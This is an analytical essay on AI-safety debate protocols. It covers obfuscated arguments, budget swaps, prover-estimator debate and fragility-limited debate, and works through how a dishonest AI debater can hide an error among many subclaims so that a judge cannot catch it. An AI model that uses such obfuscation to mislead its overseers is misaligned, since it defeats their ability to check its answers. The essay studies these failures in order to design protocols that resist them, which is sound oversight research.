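Bob can be sure of his answer without knowing p or q. If N were prime, dividing a^(N−1) by N would leave a remainder of 1 for every whole number a from 1 to N − 1. A single a that leaves any other remainder proves that N is not prime. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without revealing that it is 7 × 13. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites the Miller–Rabin test, which builds on this idea and also detects non-primes that the simple version misses. An ordinary computer can run it on a 600-digit number in a fraction of a second.

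Alice argues as follows:

1. She divides the numbers from 2 to N − 1 into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. If every one of these claims is true, N is prime.
2. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, because N has factors. At most two are false, namely those for the intervals that contain p and q.
3. Bob has to choose an interval to dispute. Unless he is extremely lucky, it contains no factor, and Alice's claim about it is true.
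4. Alice divides that interval into smaller ones, Bob chooses again, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge divides N by it, finds a remainder, and declares Alice the winner.

With a million intervals, each equally likely to contain a factor, Bob's chance of making a good first choice is at most two in a million. He would have to search them all to be certain of winning. Knowing the length of the secret primes hardly helps him, because there are about 2¹⁰²³ numbers of that length.

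Each of Alice's subclaims looks simpler than the original question but is much harder to decide. Suppose Bob had a quick way to tell whether N has a factor in a given interval. He could check the lower half of the possible range, keep halving the range that must contain the factor, and find p after about a thousand questions. Checking the subclaims quickly would therefore let him factor N quickly, and nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer. RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. Bob can detect from the remainders that a factor exists, but not where it is.

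Bob might instead offer his own argument, by running the test and proving that the test is reliable. Alice can then make the same complaint about his proof that he made about her argument, that it contains a mistake somewhere but she can't tell where. *Debate update* concedes that this probably wouldn't fool a judge. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in a proof like his, unlike finding one in her intervals, is much easier than factoring N, so if Alice can't find a mistake in his proof, there probably isn't one.

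Best-answer questions can have the same structure. To claim that no candidate beats a, a debater can divide the set of candidates A into groups A₁, …, A_k and claim of each group that

∀b ∈ Aᵢ: not (b ≻ a).

If a better candidate exists, at least one of these claims is false. Bob might have a good argument that one exists without being able to name it, just as he knows that N has a factor. He would then have to guess which group to search. More often, he won't know that a better candidate exists, and Alice may not know either. This is the weak obfuscated argument, in which Alice may honestly defend the best answer she has found.

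### Why judges can't simply distrust long arguments

In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, so the judge could not reliably reject only the obfuscated ones. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about a circular train track and one about a ball on a string.

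The honest arguments were also long, and a few mistakes could have ruined them too. When the team wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, one already had about 30 claims before even half of it had been expanded. At the lowest level, the two sides often disagreed only about whether a claim was certain or very likely, and the widest gap was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim about unfamiliar physics.

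An honest argument and an obfuscated one look much the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater says the argument is too likely to contain a mistake somewhere, and the other says it isn't. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. The judge could tell them apart by checking enough steps, but then the debaters might as well write out their full arguments and have a program check everything.

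A reader of *Debate update* suggested letting the honest debater start a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted it would be enough. An expert may distrust an argument because similar approaches have become messy before, and a judge who has never worked on such problems can't check that experience. Barnes gave Filan the example of two debaters who disagree about whether to analyse a problem in terms of energy or forces. Each can say that their approach has worked better before, but neither has a logical argument for it.

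Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that the debaters could search it for errors, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many errors. They believed that neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the experiments and suggest that debates may tend towards it in some settings. Barnes was more cautious about the evidence. She told Filan that the team had written some obfuscated arguments, reviewed them, and judged that someone who practised could become good at producing them. They had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the method works in general, and she didn't think others should necessarily believe it on this evidence. The team also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The experiments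 show that capable people can get stuck in this way on hard physics problems, but not how often it happens.

### Whether the problem will matter in practice

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, thought people had overstated the problem of obfuscated arguments. In a 2023 discussion that thezvi's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* draws on, Leike said there had never been good reason to expect debate and similar methods to keep working indefinitely as AI systems improved. He also didn't expect the problem to be "a big blocker for a while" for some of the team's most important tasks, especially alignment research. Christiano partly agreed. He called obfuscated arguments a big part of what stops debate from scaling indefinitely, but saw little sign that they were a practical problem for systems only modestly more capable than people.

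Leike's reply is about timing, and it is less reassuring now than it was. Leike said in the same discussion that language models had not yet been good enough to do much more than write critiques. Alignment research also involves many best-answer questions, such as which experiment to run next, and the reasons for choosing an experiment often rest on experience that a judge can't check.

In a 2024 reply to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Barnes wondered whether obfuscated arguments are possible only in certain circumstances that people could learn to recognise. To make such an argument, Alice has to spread the chance of error thinly over many subclaims. This is easy with factors, since a secret prime could be in almost any interval, but it may often be hard. If Alice mistranslates a language, for instance, she might soon contradict herself. Barnes proposed trying to build an obfuscated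 argument about the primality test itself to see whether anything prevents it. She also saw a difficulty for this hopeful view, because AI systems learn shortcuts from their training data that are hard to justify in a debate.

Barnes returned to the question in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a protocol built to avoid the problem. She thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscated arguments would fail if the debaters' knowledge had even a fairly modest amount of structure. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics. If they had relied more on independent lines of evidence, one mistake would have done less damage to their case. But she didn't think the new protocol should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, since it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano gave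 in 2020.

### What kind of experiment could find the problem

In the same comments, Irving said that most experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so few researchers had looked into the details. Irving hoped for more debates with human participants and for datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

Barnes replied that experimenters should use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and should ask whether those judges reach the right answer "with very high reliability", not just whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing a small improvement takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and said that a high standard of success had set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

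The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions from the same results. Suppose that judges are right in 60% of 500 consultancies and in 70% of 500 debates. Debate has succeeded by the usual standard, because the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But judges still got 150 debates wrong and someone needs to find out why, so debate has failed by Barnes's standard. If obfuscated arguments caused even a few of those errors, training could make this failure much more common, since it reinforces whatever wins debates.

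## The view that unequal compute budgets can settle the dispute

When refuting a weak answer takes a lot of work, a developer can add compute and see whether the verdict changes. Irving, who co-wrote the June 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, suggested this in a reply to Barnes in the post's comments. Irving also distinguished there between a common, mild kind of obfuscated argument and the severe kind in the factoring example.

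Irving thought that "weak obfuscated arguments" occur often, because examples are easy to construct. In one, Alice thinks for some time and gives her best answer so far, though she might know that more work would uncover better ones. This can happen on any task like "find me the best X". In most such cases, Irving wrote, Bob can win if he is allowed more resources, so people can settle the matter by "seeing if the answer flips based on who gets more resources."

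Every step of a weak obfuscated argument may be right, so Bob may have to find a better answer instead of an error. As with severe obfuscated arguments, his chances depend on how much work he can do.

### Running one dispute twice

Irving's suggestion takes up only a few sentences and names no budgets. The following procedure, a budget swap, is a reconstruction:

1. Two copies of one model, Alice and Bob, receive the same question. The developer chooses a smaller compute budget, c, and a larger one, k × c.
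2. In one run, Alice may spend c and Bob may spend k × c on finding an answer and preparing a case for it. They debate, and the judge picks a winner without knowing who had more compute.
3. In another run, Alice may spend k × c and Bob may spend c.
4. The developer compares the two verdicts.

If Alice wins both runs, her case has held up against an opponent with k times her compute. If the debater with the larger budget wins each run, the verdict depends on who could search for longer. The debater with the smaller budget could also win each run, but for large k this should be rare unless the judge can't tell the answers apart.

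For example, if Alice and Bob searched for the shortest walking tour of South Korean bars as Helsgaun did, one for an hour and the other for a day, the one with the day would find a shorter tour and win both runs. If they had a day and 24 days instead, both would offer the tour that later turned out to be the shortest possible, so they would have nothing to dispute.

On a question with a checkable chain of reasoning, by contrast, an honest debater should win both runs under the doubly-efficient rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, as long as c is enough compute to carry out the task once.

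Debate researchers already run debates twice because some answers are easier to defend than others. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two models argued for opposing answers to reading-comprehension questions, then swapped answers and debated again. The experimenters averaged the results to see which model was more persuasive. Averaging the results of a budget swap would hide the effect of the larger budget, which the swap is meant to reveal. If the debater with the larger budget wins both runs, Alice and Bob have one win each and equal average scores.

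The second run matters most when the two sides aren't interchangeable, for example because Alice and Bob must each defend a fixed answer or because the judge favours whoever speaks first. If they are identical copies that search from scratch each time and speak in random order, the second run is only another sample of how often the larger budget wins.

### What to conclude when the verdict changes

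Irving did not say what a judge should conclude if the answer flips. Write a(c) for the answer Alice finds with budget c, and b(c) for Bob's. If the debaters search afresh in each run and the judge is right both times, a flip establishes that

b(kc) ≻ a(c) and a(kc) ≻ b(c).

Neither of the answers found with the smaller budget is the best. The developer doesn't learn which of the other two is better, since neither debate compared a(kc) with b(kc). A third debate could do so.

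The strictest response is to reject both debaters' claims to have the best answer. This may be sensible before an irreversible decision, but if more search always helps, the judge would never accept any answer. Another response is to raise both budgets and repeat the swap until the verdict stops changing. This seems closest to Irving's talk of settling things, although nobody can say in advance how large the budgets must be.

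The judge could also accept the better answer and report it as the best so far, along with the amount of search behind it. A debater can honestly claim that a draft is the best found in 100 hours, and the claim stays true even if someone later finds a better one. That is usually enough for someone planning a holiday, but a company choosing a design for a dam might want to know what another 1,000 hours of search would have found.

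The choice also affects training. When the verdict flips, each debater has one win and one loss, so if every win earns the same reward, the two runs cancel out. That is fair to a debater who lost only because it had less time, but it doesn't teach the model to search better. It also doesn't discourage a debater from saying "best" when it should have said "best so far", unless the rules make that a separate claim that the opponent can challenge.

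### The odds when search is random

A simple model shows how often to expect a flip. Suppose each unit of compute lets a debater draw one candidate at random from a shared source, and no two candidates are equally good. Each debater offers the best candidate it has drawn, and the judge always recognises the better of the two.

If Alice draws 10 candidates and Bob draws 100, there are 110 in total. Each is equally likely to be the best, and Bob holds 100 of them, so he wins with probability 100/110, or about 91%. In general, the debater with k times the compute wins with probability

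k / (k + 1).

With equal budgets, the result is a coin toss. If the debaters draw new candidates for the second run, the larger budget wins both runs with probability (10/11)², or about 83%. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

| Larger budget | Larger budget wins a given run | Larger budget wins both | Same debater wins both | Smaller budget wins both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67% | 44% | 44% | 11% |
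| 10 times | 91% | 83% | 17% | 1% |
| 100 times | 99% | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Alice and Bob search equally well in this model, so if one of them wins both runs, it is by luck. When one budget is only twice the other, this happens as often as the debater with more compute winning each run. A developer who swapped the budgets once and saw Alice win twice would therefore learn almost nothing about her answer.

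Drawing new candidates for each run makes little difference. The larger budget wins both runs 83% of the time with new candidates, and 82% of the time if a debater's 10 candidates are always among its 100. In the second case, Alice wins both runs only if one of her 10 candidates beats all 100 of Bob's.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of the time, as the random-draw model predicts. Jones suggested that each program might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that the program with the better pick wins. With evidence from only one game, though, Jones could only call the agreement with the model "serendipity".

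Those programs differed in how much compute went into training them, while a budget swap changes how much a trained model may use on one question. Jones also varied how far ahead the programs searched during play. Ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search, so extra search helped a great deal, though somewhat less than extra training. The gains from extra search eventually levelled off for any given program.

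### Shallow answers as a matter of degree

Debate normally ends with a winner and a loser, which is awkward when an answer is good but could be better. Repeatedly swapping the debaters' budgets would instead measure how often the debater with the larger budget wins.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a way to turn such a rate into a measure of how much compute matters. They treat a contest as a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength. In several games, including Hex, chess and Go, strength grows as a power of compute. If a debater's strength is proportional to its compute raised to a power α, the debater with k times the compute wins with probability

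kᵅ / (kᵅ + 1).

The random draws correspond to α = 1. If α is 0, extra compute makes no difference and the debater with the larger budget wins half the time. Suppose a developer runs many swaps with a tenfold difference and the debater with the larger budget wins 76% of the runs. Then α is about ½, so multiplying a debater's compute by 100 multiplies its strength by only 10. The developer can report α and see whether it falls as both budgets rise.

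In the model with random draws, the advantage of a tenfold larger budget never falls. A debater with 10,000 candidates beats one with 1,000 exactly as often as a debater with 100 beats one with 10. But if there are only 20 possible holiday destinations, extra searching soon stops helping much. A debater who picks at random 10 times, with repeats allowed, misses the best destination 60% of the time, while one who picks 100 times misses it 0.6% of the time. With budgets of 10 and 100, the debater with the larger budget will often win, but with 100 and 1,000, both debaters will nearly always name the same place.

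Between these extremes, Fogelson and colleagues report that a model's performance on a task often improves over a wide range of compute and then levels off. Verdicts might therefore stop changing at budgets that developers can afford. Even then, a stable verdict would not prove that the answer is the best, since both budgets may be too small to find a better one, or the models may not be using their full abilities.

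The rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning answers are. Suppose each random candidate's quality score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of 10 averages about 91 and the best of 100 averages about 99, an improvement most people would value. If the scores ranged only from 99 to 100, the averages would be about 99.91 and 99.99, and hardly anyone would care about the difference. The larger budget would win 91% of the time in both cases. To decide whether further search is worthwhile, the developer would need the judge to estimate the size of the improvement as well as pick the winner.

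### What a budget swap costs

A debate in which each debater has a budget of c uses 2c of compute, ignoring the judge's time. A budget swap uses 2(1 + k)c, which for a tenfold difference (k = 10) is 22c, or eleven times as much.

One swap is seldom enough, because chance affects the result too much. Five swaps give ten runs and use 110c of compute. The developer might decide that compute matters if the side with the larger budget wins at least eight of the ten. This would happen 94% of the time with the random draws, and about 5% of the time if compute made no difference.

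Raising the budgets takes far more compute. One swap at each of the smaller budgets c, 10c and 100c, with the other debater given ten times as much, uses 2,442c in total, and the last swap accounts for nine tenths of it. Since training involves many debates, a developer would probably have to save budget swaps for a sample of questions, or for the few plans and designs where missing a better one would be a serious loss.

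The compute might also be more useful elsewhere. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that three small language models discussing a question for three rounds did no better than a majority vote over nine independent answers, which used the same amount of compute. Most of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. The models were cooperating, with no judge, on questions that had known right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial debate is wasteful. But it does raise the question of why a developer should use compute on two debates instead of one long search.

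A long search could reveal whether more compute still helps. As Helsgaun's tours got shorter, anyone watching could see that the search was still making progress. But nobody can measure the quality of a contract as exactly as the length of a tour, so a judge would have to compare a draft that took ten hours with one that took a hundred, and debate is a way of helping the judge do that. Budget swaps are therefore most useful for answers whose quality is hard to measure, but a judge is also most likely to be wrong about those answers. A debater might also spend its extra hours making a mediocre draft sound better.

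### When a larger budget still finds nothing

Irving acknowledged in a comment that the method would fail on the factoring example because of the "extremely wide gap between nothing and finding a prime factor." With ten times the compute, Bob still finds no factor, so Alice's false claim wins both runs. A developer who took a consistent verdict as proof would accept the claim. Irving concluded that someone would have to show that such gaps occur only with "extra structure that can be exploited."

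*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had explored one way to exploit such structure. Bob may make up a problem like Alice's whose solution he already knows. For example, he can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the result lie. The copy hasn't seen the debate and can't tell Bob's number from the real one. If it can't answer, the judge has reason to doubt that Alice knew what was in her intervals.

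One reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the two problems were about equally hard, and that nobody knew how to state that assumption usefully. Bob also can't prepare a solution in advance for some problems. Proof-of-work puzzles, for example, ask for an input that a scrambling function will turn into a particular kind of output, and making a solved puzzle can be as hard as solving one.

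Some best-answer questions do allow the trick. The post mentions the planted clique problem, in which someone secretly connects every point in a group to all the others in that group within a random network. Bob could ask a fresh copy of Alice to find the largest fully connected group. If the copy used a compute budget of c and returned a much smaller group than the one he planted, the judge would know that a search with that budget can miss much better answers. The trick would be much harder with a contract or a research plan, since Bob would first have to write an unusually good one.

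### The lack of any direct test

Nobody appears to have published a formal analysis or experimental test of the budget swap since Irving suggested it. Some experiments vary how much weaker the judge is than the debaters, which is a different kind of inequality. Carro and colleagues, for instance, used the same debater throughout and changed only the judge.

The nearest theoretical result is in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate. They proved that a debater checking a dishonest argument can gain the advantage on average with only slightly more compute than the debater making it. A budget swap also includes the reverse case, in which the debater making the argument has more compute, and they did not consider that case.

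That half may be the dangerous one. In later comments, Irving explained that this line of research had for years assumed that Alice and Bob have similar heuristics and computational power. If Alice were a stronger model, she might make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. In a budget swap, Alice and Bob are still copies of one model and share its learned heuristics, but one has much more time to use them. Nobody has measured how much a copy with ten times the compute behaves like a stronger model.

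Researchers could start with problems whose best answers they know, such as traveling salesman problems with a tour that has been proven shortest. The judge would see only the debaters' arguments. The researchers could then check whether the judge stops favoring the debater with more compute when the debaters reach the shortest tour, or well before.

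## The view that fragile arguments should be disallowed

A budget swap changes how much compute each side has but keeps the rules of debate. Some researchers have instead changed the rules so that a debater can't benefit from an argument that one hidden error would overturn. Such an argument gets very little reward under prover-estimator debate (2025) and loses outright under the newer protocol of Li and colleagues.

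### Prover-estimator debate

In the physics debates, Bob had to find the subclaim that was wrong. Prover-estimator debate only requires him to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice decides where to continue. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe rules that work roughly like this:

1. Alice makes a claim. Bob estimates the probability that it is true, and Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right.
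2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim. An estimate may depend on earlier subclaims, so he can say that the tenth must be false if the first nine are true.
4. The judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier one. Alice gains if the earlier estimate was off in the direction she named, and loses if she named the wrong direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, says how Bob's estimate for it is wrong, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim.
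6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses depending on whether she was right about Bob's estimate.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice's main claim is false because one of its ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which one. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess, and he would guess wrong nine times out of ten. Here he can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that they can't all be true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten, but her reward depends on the size of Bob's error. She gains 0.1 nine times and loses 0.9 once, so her average gain is zero.

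Each round has higher stakes than all the earlier rounds combined. This protects an honest Alice if Bob keeps denying the truth. He must eventually give an accurate estimate or face the judge in the last round, and Alice then gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

### What stability requires

The rules help an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. In an example from Brown-Cohen and Irving, someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with about 95%.

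An argument meets this standard if it rests on three independent pieces of evidence, any two of which would be enough. If each piece has a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 97% chance that at least two are. If the conclusion needs all three, the chance that the argument holds is only 73%.

Bob could exploit instability in a longer argument. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. Bob says that each is 99% likely and that the main claim is therefore only 37% likely. His estimates are consistent with each other, and his estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point. Alice therefore has no large error to point to, even though Bob has badly misjudged the main claim.

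In the post's comments, Barnes observed that the requirement rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She added that an argument must also be compact, and that compactness trades off against stability. Irving said that Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims.

The known way to make an argument stable is to back each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But it is often hard to tell whether evidence is independent. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, that an AI system might offer many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source. Asking more human judges doesn't necessarily help,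 because they tend to share biases.

AISI also expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. A debater may have to spell out what a vague question means before presenting any evidence, and if that interpretation is wrong, the evidence won't support the conclusion, however much of it there is. The holiday debate would have such a point if Alice and Bob first had to settle whether the traveller cares more about warmth or cost.

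For some questions, nobody knows what independent evidence would look like. Jacob Pfau, another commenter on the post, suggested a test in which two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses some other theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe another correct proof, and the honest one would then have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural. Pfau meant such questions to stand in for research advice in general.

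### A guarantee that holds on average

If Alice's argument is stable and she tells the truth, she can secure a certain minimum reward. If she lies, Bob can keep her expected reward close to zero using about as much compute as she has. Honesty therefore gives her a higher expected reward, even when she has hidden an error that neither of them could find.

The second half of the guarantee doesn't depend on stability. If no stable argument exists, Alice still doesn't benefit from lying, but she may be unable to earn her reward honestly either. Barnes therefore thought the protocol left the original problem open, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

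The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues explain that it is enough to make trained debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions, but it doesn't ensure that honesty is the best strategy on each one. A developer who needs a design for a particular dam can't tell whether that question is one of the exceptions.

Bob also has to adapt his strategy to Alice's. For any dishonest strategy she adopts, some reply defeats it, but the reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Training has to keep Bob well adapted to Alice as she changes. AISI points out that the proof that Bob's reply exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm to find it, and suspects that this is unavoidable. Bob can carry out the reply with little compute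 once he has it, but that doesn't establish that ordinary training would find it.

A biased judge would weaken the guarantee too. Charlie Steiner asked in the comments what would happen if people always rated negatively worded claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could steer the debate towards claims that trigger the bias. Bob would then have to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving replied that systematic human error was a big issue, and that better protocols might handle some kinds of it.

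### A trial with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice claimed that a particular answer was correct, then split the claim into subclaims about the passage. Two stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge, and the experimenters took a majority vote over repeated checks.

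In the main experiment, Alice and Bob started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each, the models debated every question in a batch three times. Bob learned after every iteration and Alice after every fifth, which gave Bob time to adapt to her. Bob's training minimised his Brier score, the squared difference between the probability he gave a subclaim and the outcome, which is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false.

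Neither model improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Alice's behaviour barely changed from the original model's, so Guan and Hou judged that an untrained Alice would probably have done about as well. Models with three billion and eight billion parameters showed similar problems. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

One transcript from the three-billion-parameter model helps explain this. Alice's first subclaim didn't represent her main claim, and her next subclaim had little to do with the first. Bob's estimates stayed near 50% at every level, although he could read the passage. The protocol can't reward good arguments if Alice can't yet write subclaims that are relevant to her main claim.

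Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory can't automatically be learned in training. They call the failures structural and not merely a result of scale, but their evidence is weak, since they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy judging among the likely causes. They say the results don't refute the protocol. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, so their trial doesn't show whether prover-estimator debate would stop them.

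### Letting the opponent reject a fragile argument

The protocol of Li and colleagues is simpler, and Bob never has to estimate a probability. Before the debate, everyone agrees on how the subclaims combine, for example that a claim is true if most of its subclaims are. They also set a limit on fragility, ρ (rho), and a number of levels, d. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
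2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Her answers must add up to the conclusion she is defending, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how easily errors in those answers could reverse the conclusion. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice defends it in the next round.
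5. After d rounds, the judge decides whether Alice's answer to the last subclaim is right.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent doing social science, which claims that a modelling assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the majority is really against her, at most half support the assumption, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Those papers are among the two thirds she counted as support, so a random pick from that group exposes her with probability

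(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers she has misdescribed. Ten independent picks would catch her about 94% of the time.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. Misdescribing one paper would be enough to reverse the majority, so checking one of the 50 at random might catch the error only one time in 50. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new protocol, he can instead show that the claim is too fragile, and Alice loses even if she described every paper correctly.

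Li and colleagues consider disallowing fragile arguments a natural restriction when each step relies on imprecise human judgment. For example, if reasonable readers might disagree about one paper in 20, a conclusion that depends on a majority of one deserves little trust.

### How to measure fragility

Fractional block sensitivity measures how easily errors in Alice's answers could reverse her conclusion. Computer scientists developed it to study how much of an input an algorithm has to read. According to Kulkarni and Tal's *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2016), two groups introduced it independently and showed that it is within a constant factor of an older measure, the number of places a randomised checker must inspect to verify a claim about the input.

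A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing all their answers would reverse the conclusion. In the 50-of-99 example, any single supporting paper is a sensitive block. If Alice claims 66 of 99, a sensitive block must contain at least 17 supporting papers.

Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, written fbs, is the smallest total that makes this possible:

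fbs = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q), where Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

q is the number of subclaims. If 50 of 99 papers support the claim, each of those 50 needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. If 66 of 99 support it, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If two-thirds of the papers support the claim, the sensitivity approaches 4 as the number of papers grows, which matches the 1/4 chance of catching a lie.

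The match holds for any way of combining subclaims. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. Since the total is at most ρ, he lands on a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false claim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Over d rounds, the chance of catching her is at least

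1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the chance that one debate exposes a wrong answer is 1 in 64, so running the debate 300 times would expose it about 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, the full argument would contain 970,299 claims at its lowest level, and running 300 debates would take much less work than checking them all.

This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each side does best by following the honest strategy whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument within the limit and answer its subclaims correctly. Bob can follow his part of the protocol without working out which answers are false.

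The theorem treats the judge's decision on a lowest-level claim as correct by definition. If a real judge got 1% of these claims wrong, an honest Alice would lose 1% of her debates, while a liar in the three-round example might lose only about 2.5%. Alice would still win more often by being honest, but a developer could no longer reject an answer just because its defender lost once in 300 debates.

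### Why better rules wouldn't help much

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can need far fewer human judgments. Imagine a checker that combines the judge with an honest Bob, sees Alice's entire argument, and may ask for up to m human judgments about its lowest-level claims. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is a way to change some of those judgments that reverses the right conclusion, yet alters the checker's probability of accepting it by at most

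m/ρᵈ.

The proof depends on finding a set of lowest-level claims that the checker will probably miss. The checker can ask only m questions about the argument, and some sensitive block of claims must receive no more than a 1/ρᵈ share of them. Changing the judgments in that block would change the right conclusion, but the checker would usually see the same answers.

To be right at least 90% of the time in both situations, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ judgments. In the 50-of-99 example, that comes to 40. The number of debates the protocol needs also grows in proportion to ρᵈ, so the protocol is close to the best possible for any given argument.

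The result assumes that the lowest-level questions are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle several of them. Like all earlier theory on debate, it also assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the checker can ask what a person would decide but can't inspect how they decide. Li and colleagues conclude that going further would mean relaxing this second assumption, though they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment as they would a program's.

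The limit doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge needs only one human judgment. In that protocol, the debaters must first work through the entire argument, and the lower bound counts the judgments Bob has to work out as well as those the judge requests.

Chen and colleagues, who want to do without a second debater, face a similar limit. They cite a proof that if a conclusion depends on every one of many unpredictable judgments, a checker facing a single untrusted system has to check them all. They propose adding redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. This works well for a question like whether a study has an obvious flaw, but much less well for the claim that nothing better exists.

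### Why the rules bar the claim that an answer is best

Li and colleagues don't discuss best-answer questions. The calculations below apply their definition to such questions and are not results from their paper.

Suppose Alice claims that her design beats all n alternatives. The natural subclaims are n comparisons, one for each alternative. Reversing any one comparison reverses the conclusion, so each is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, which makes the sensitivity n. With 1,000 alternatives and a limit of 10, Alice loses as soon as Bob objects, even if her design is the best.

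She can do better by defending a weaker claim. Suppose the claim fails only if more than k alternatives are better than hers, and Alice asserts that none is. It now takes k + 1 errors to reverse the conclusion, so a weight of 1/(k + 1) for each comparison is enough, and the total is

n/(k + 1).

No smaller total will do. If the weights added up to less than this, the k + 1 comparisons with the smallest weights would add up to less than 1, although together they form a sensitive block. For 1,000 alternatives, the formula gives:

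| Better alternatives allowed (k) | What Alice defends | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a false claim with one pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Her design is the best | 1,000 | At least 0.1% |
| 9 | It is among the 10 best | 100 | At least 1% |
| 99 | It is among the 100 best | 10 | At least 10% |

With a limit of 10, the strongest of these claims that Alice can defend is that her design is among the 100 best.

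Even then, she can run into trouble by being candid. If she admits that j of the alternatives are better, only k + 1 − j further errors would defeat her claim, and the sensitivity becomes

(n − j)/(k + 1 − j).

Suppose 50 alternatives are better than Alice's design. Her claim that it is among the 100 best is true, but an honest argument for it has a sensitivity of 950/50, or 19, which is over the limit, so she loses. If she falsely claims that no alternative is better, the sensitivity is 10, and Bob's random pick catches her only 5% of the time. The theorem that honesty is the better strategy doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an honest argument within the limit exists. To win honestly, Alice would have to make the weaker claim that her design is among the 145 best.

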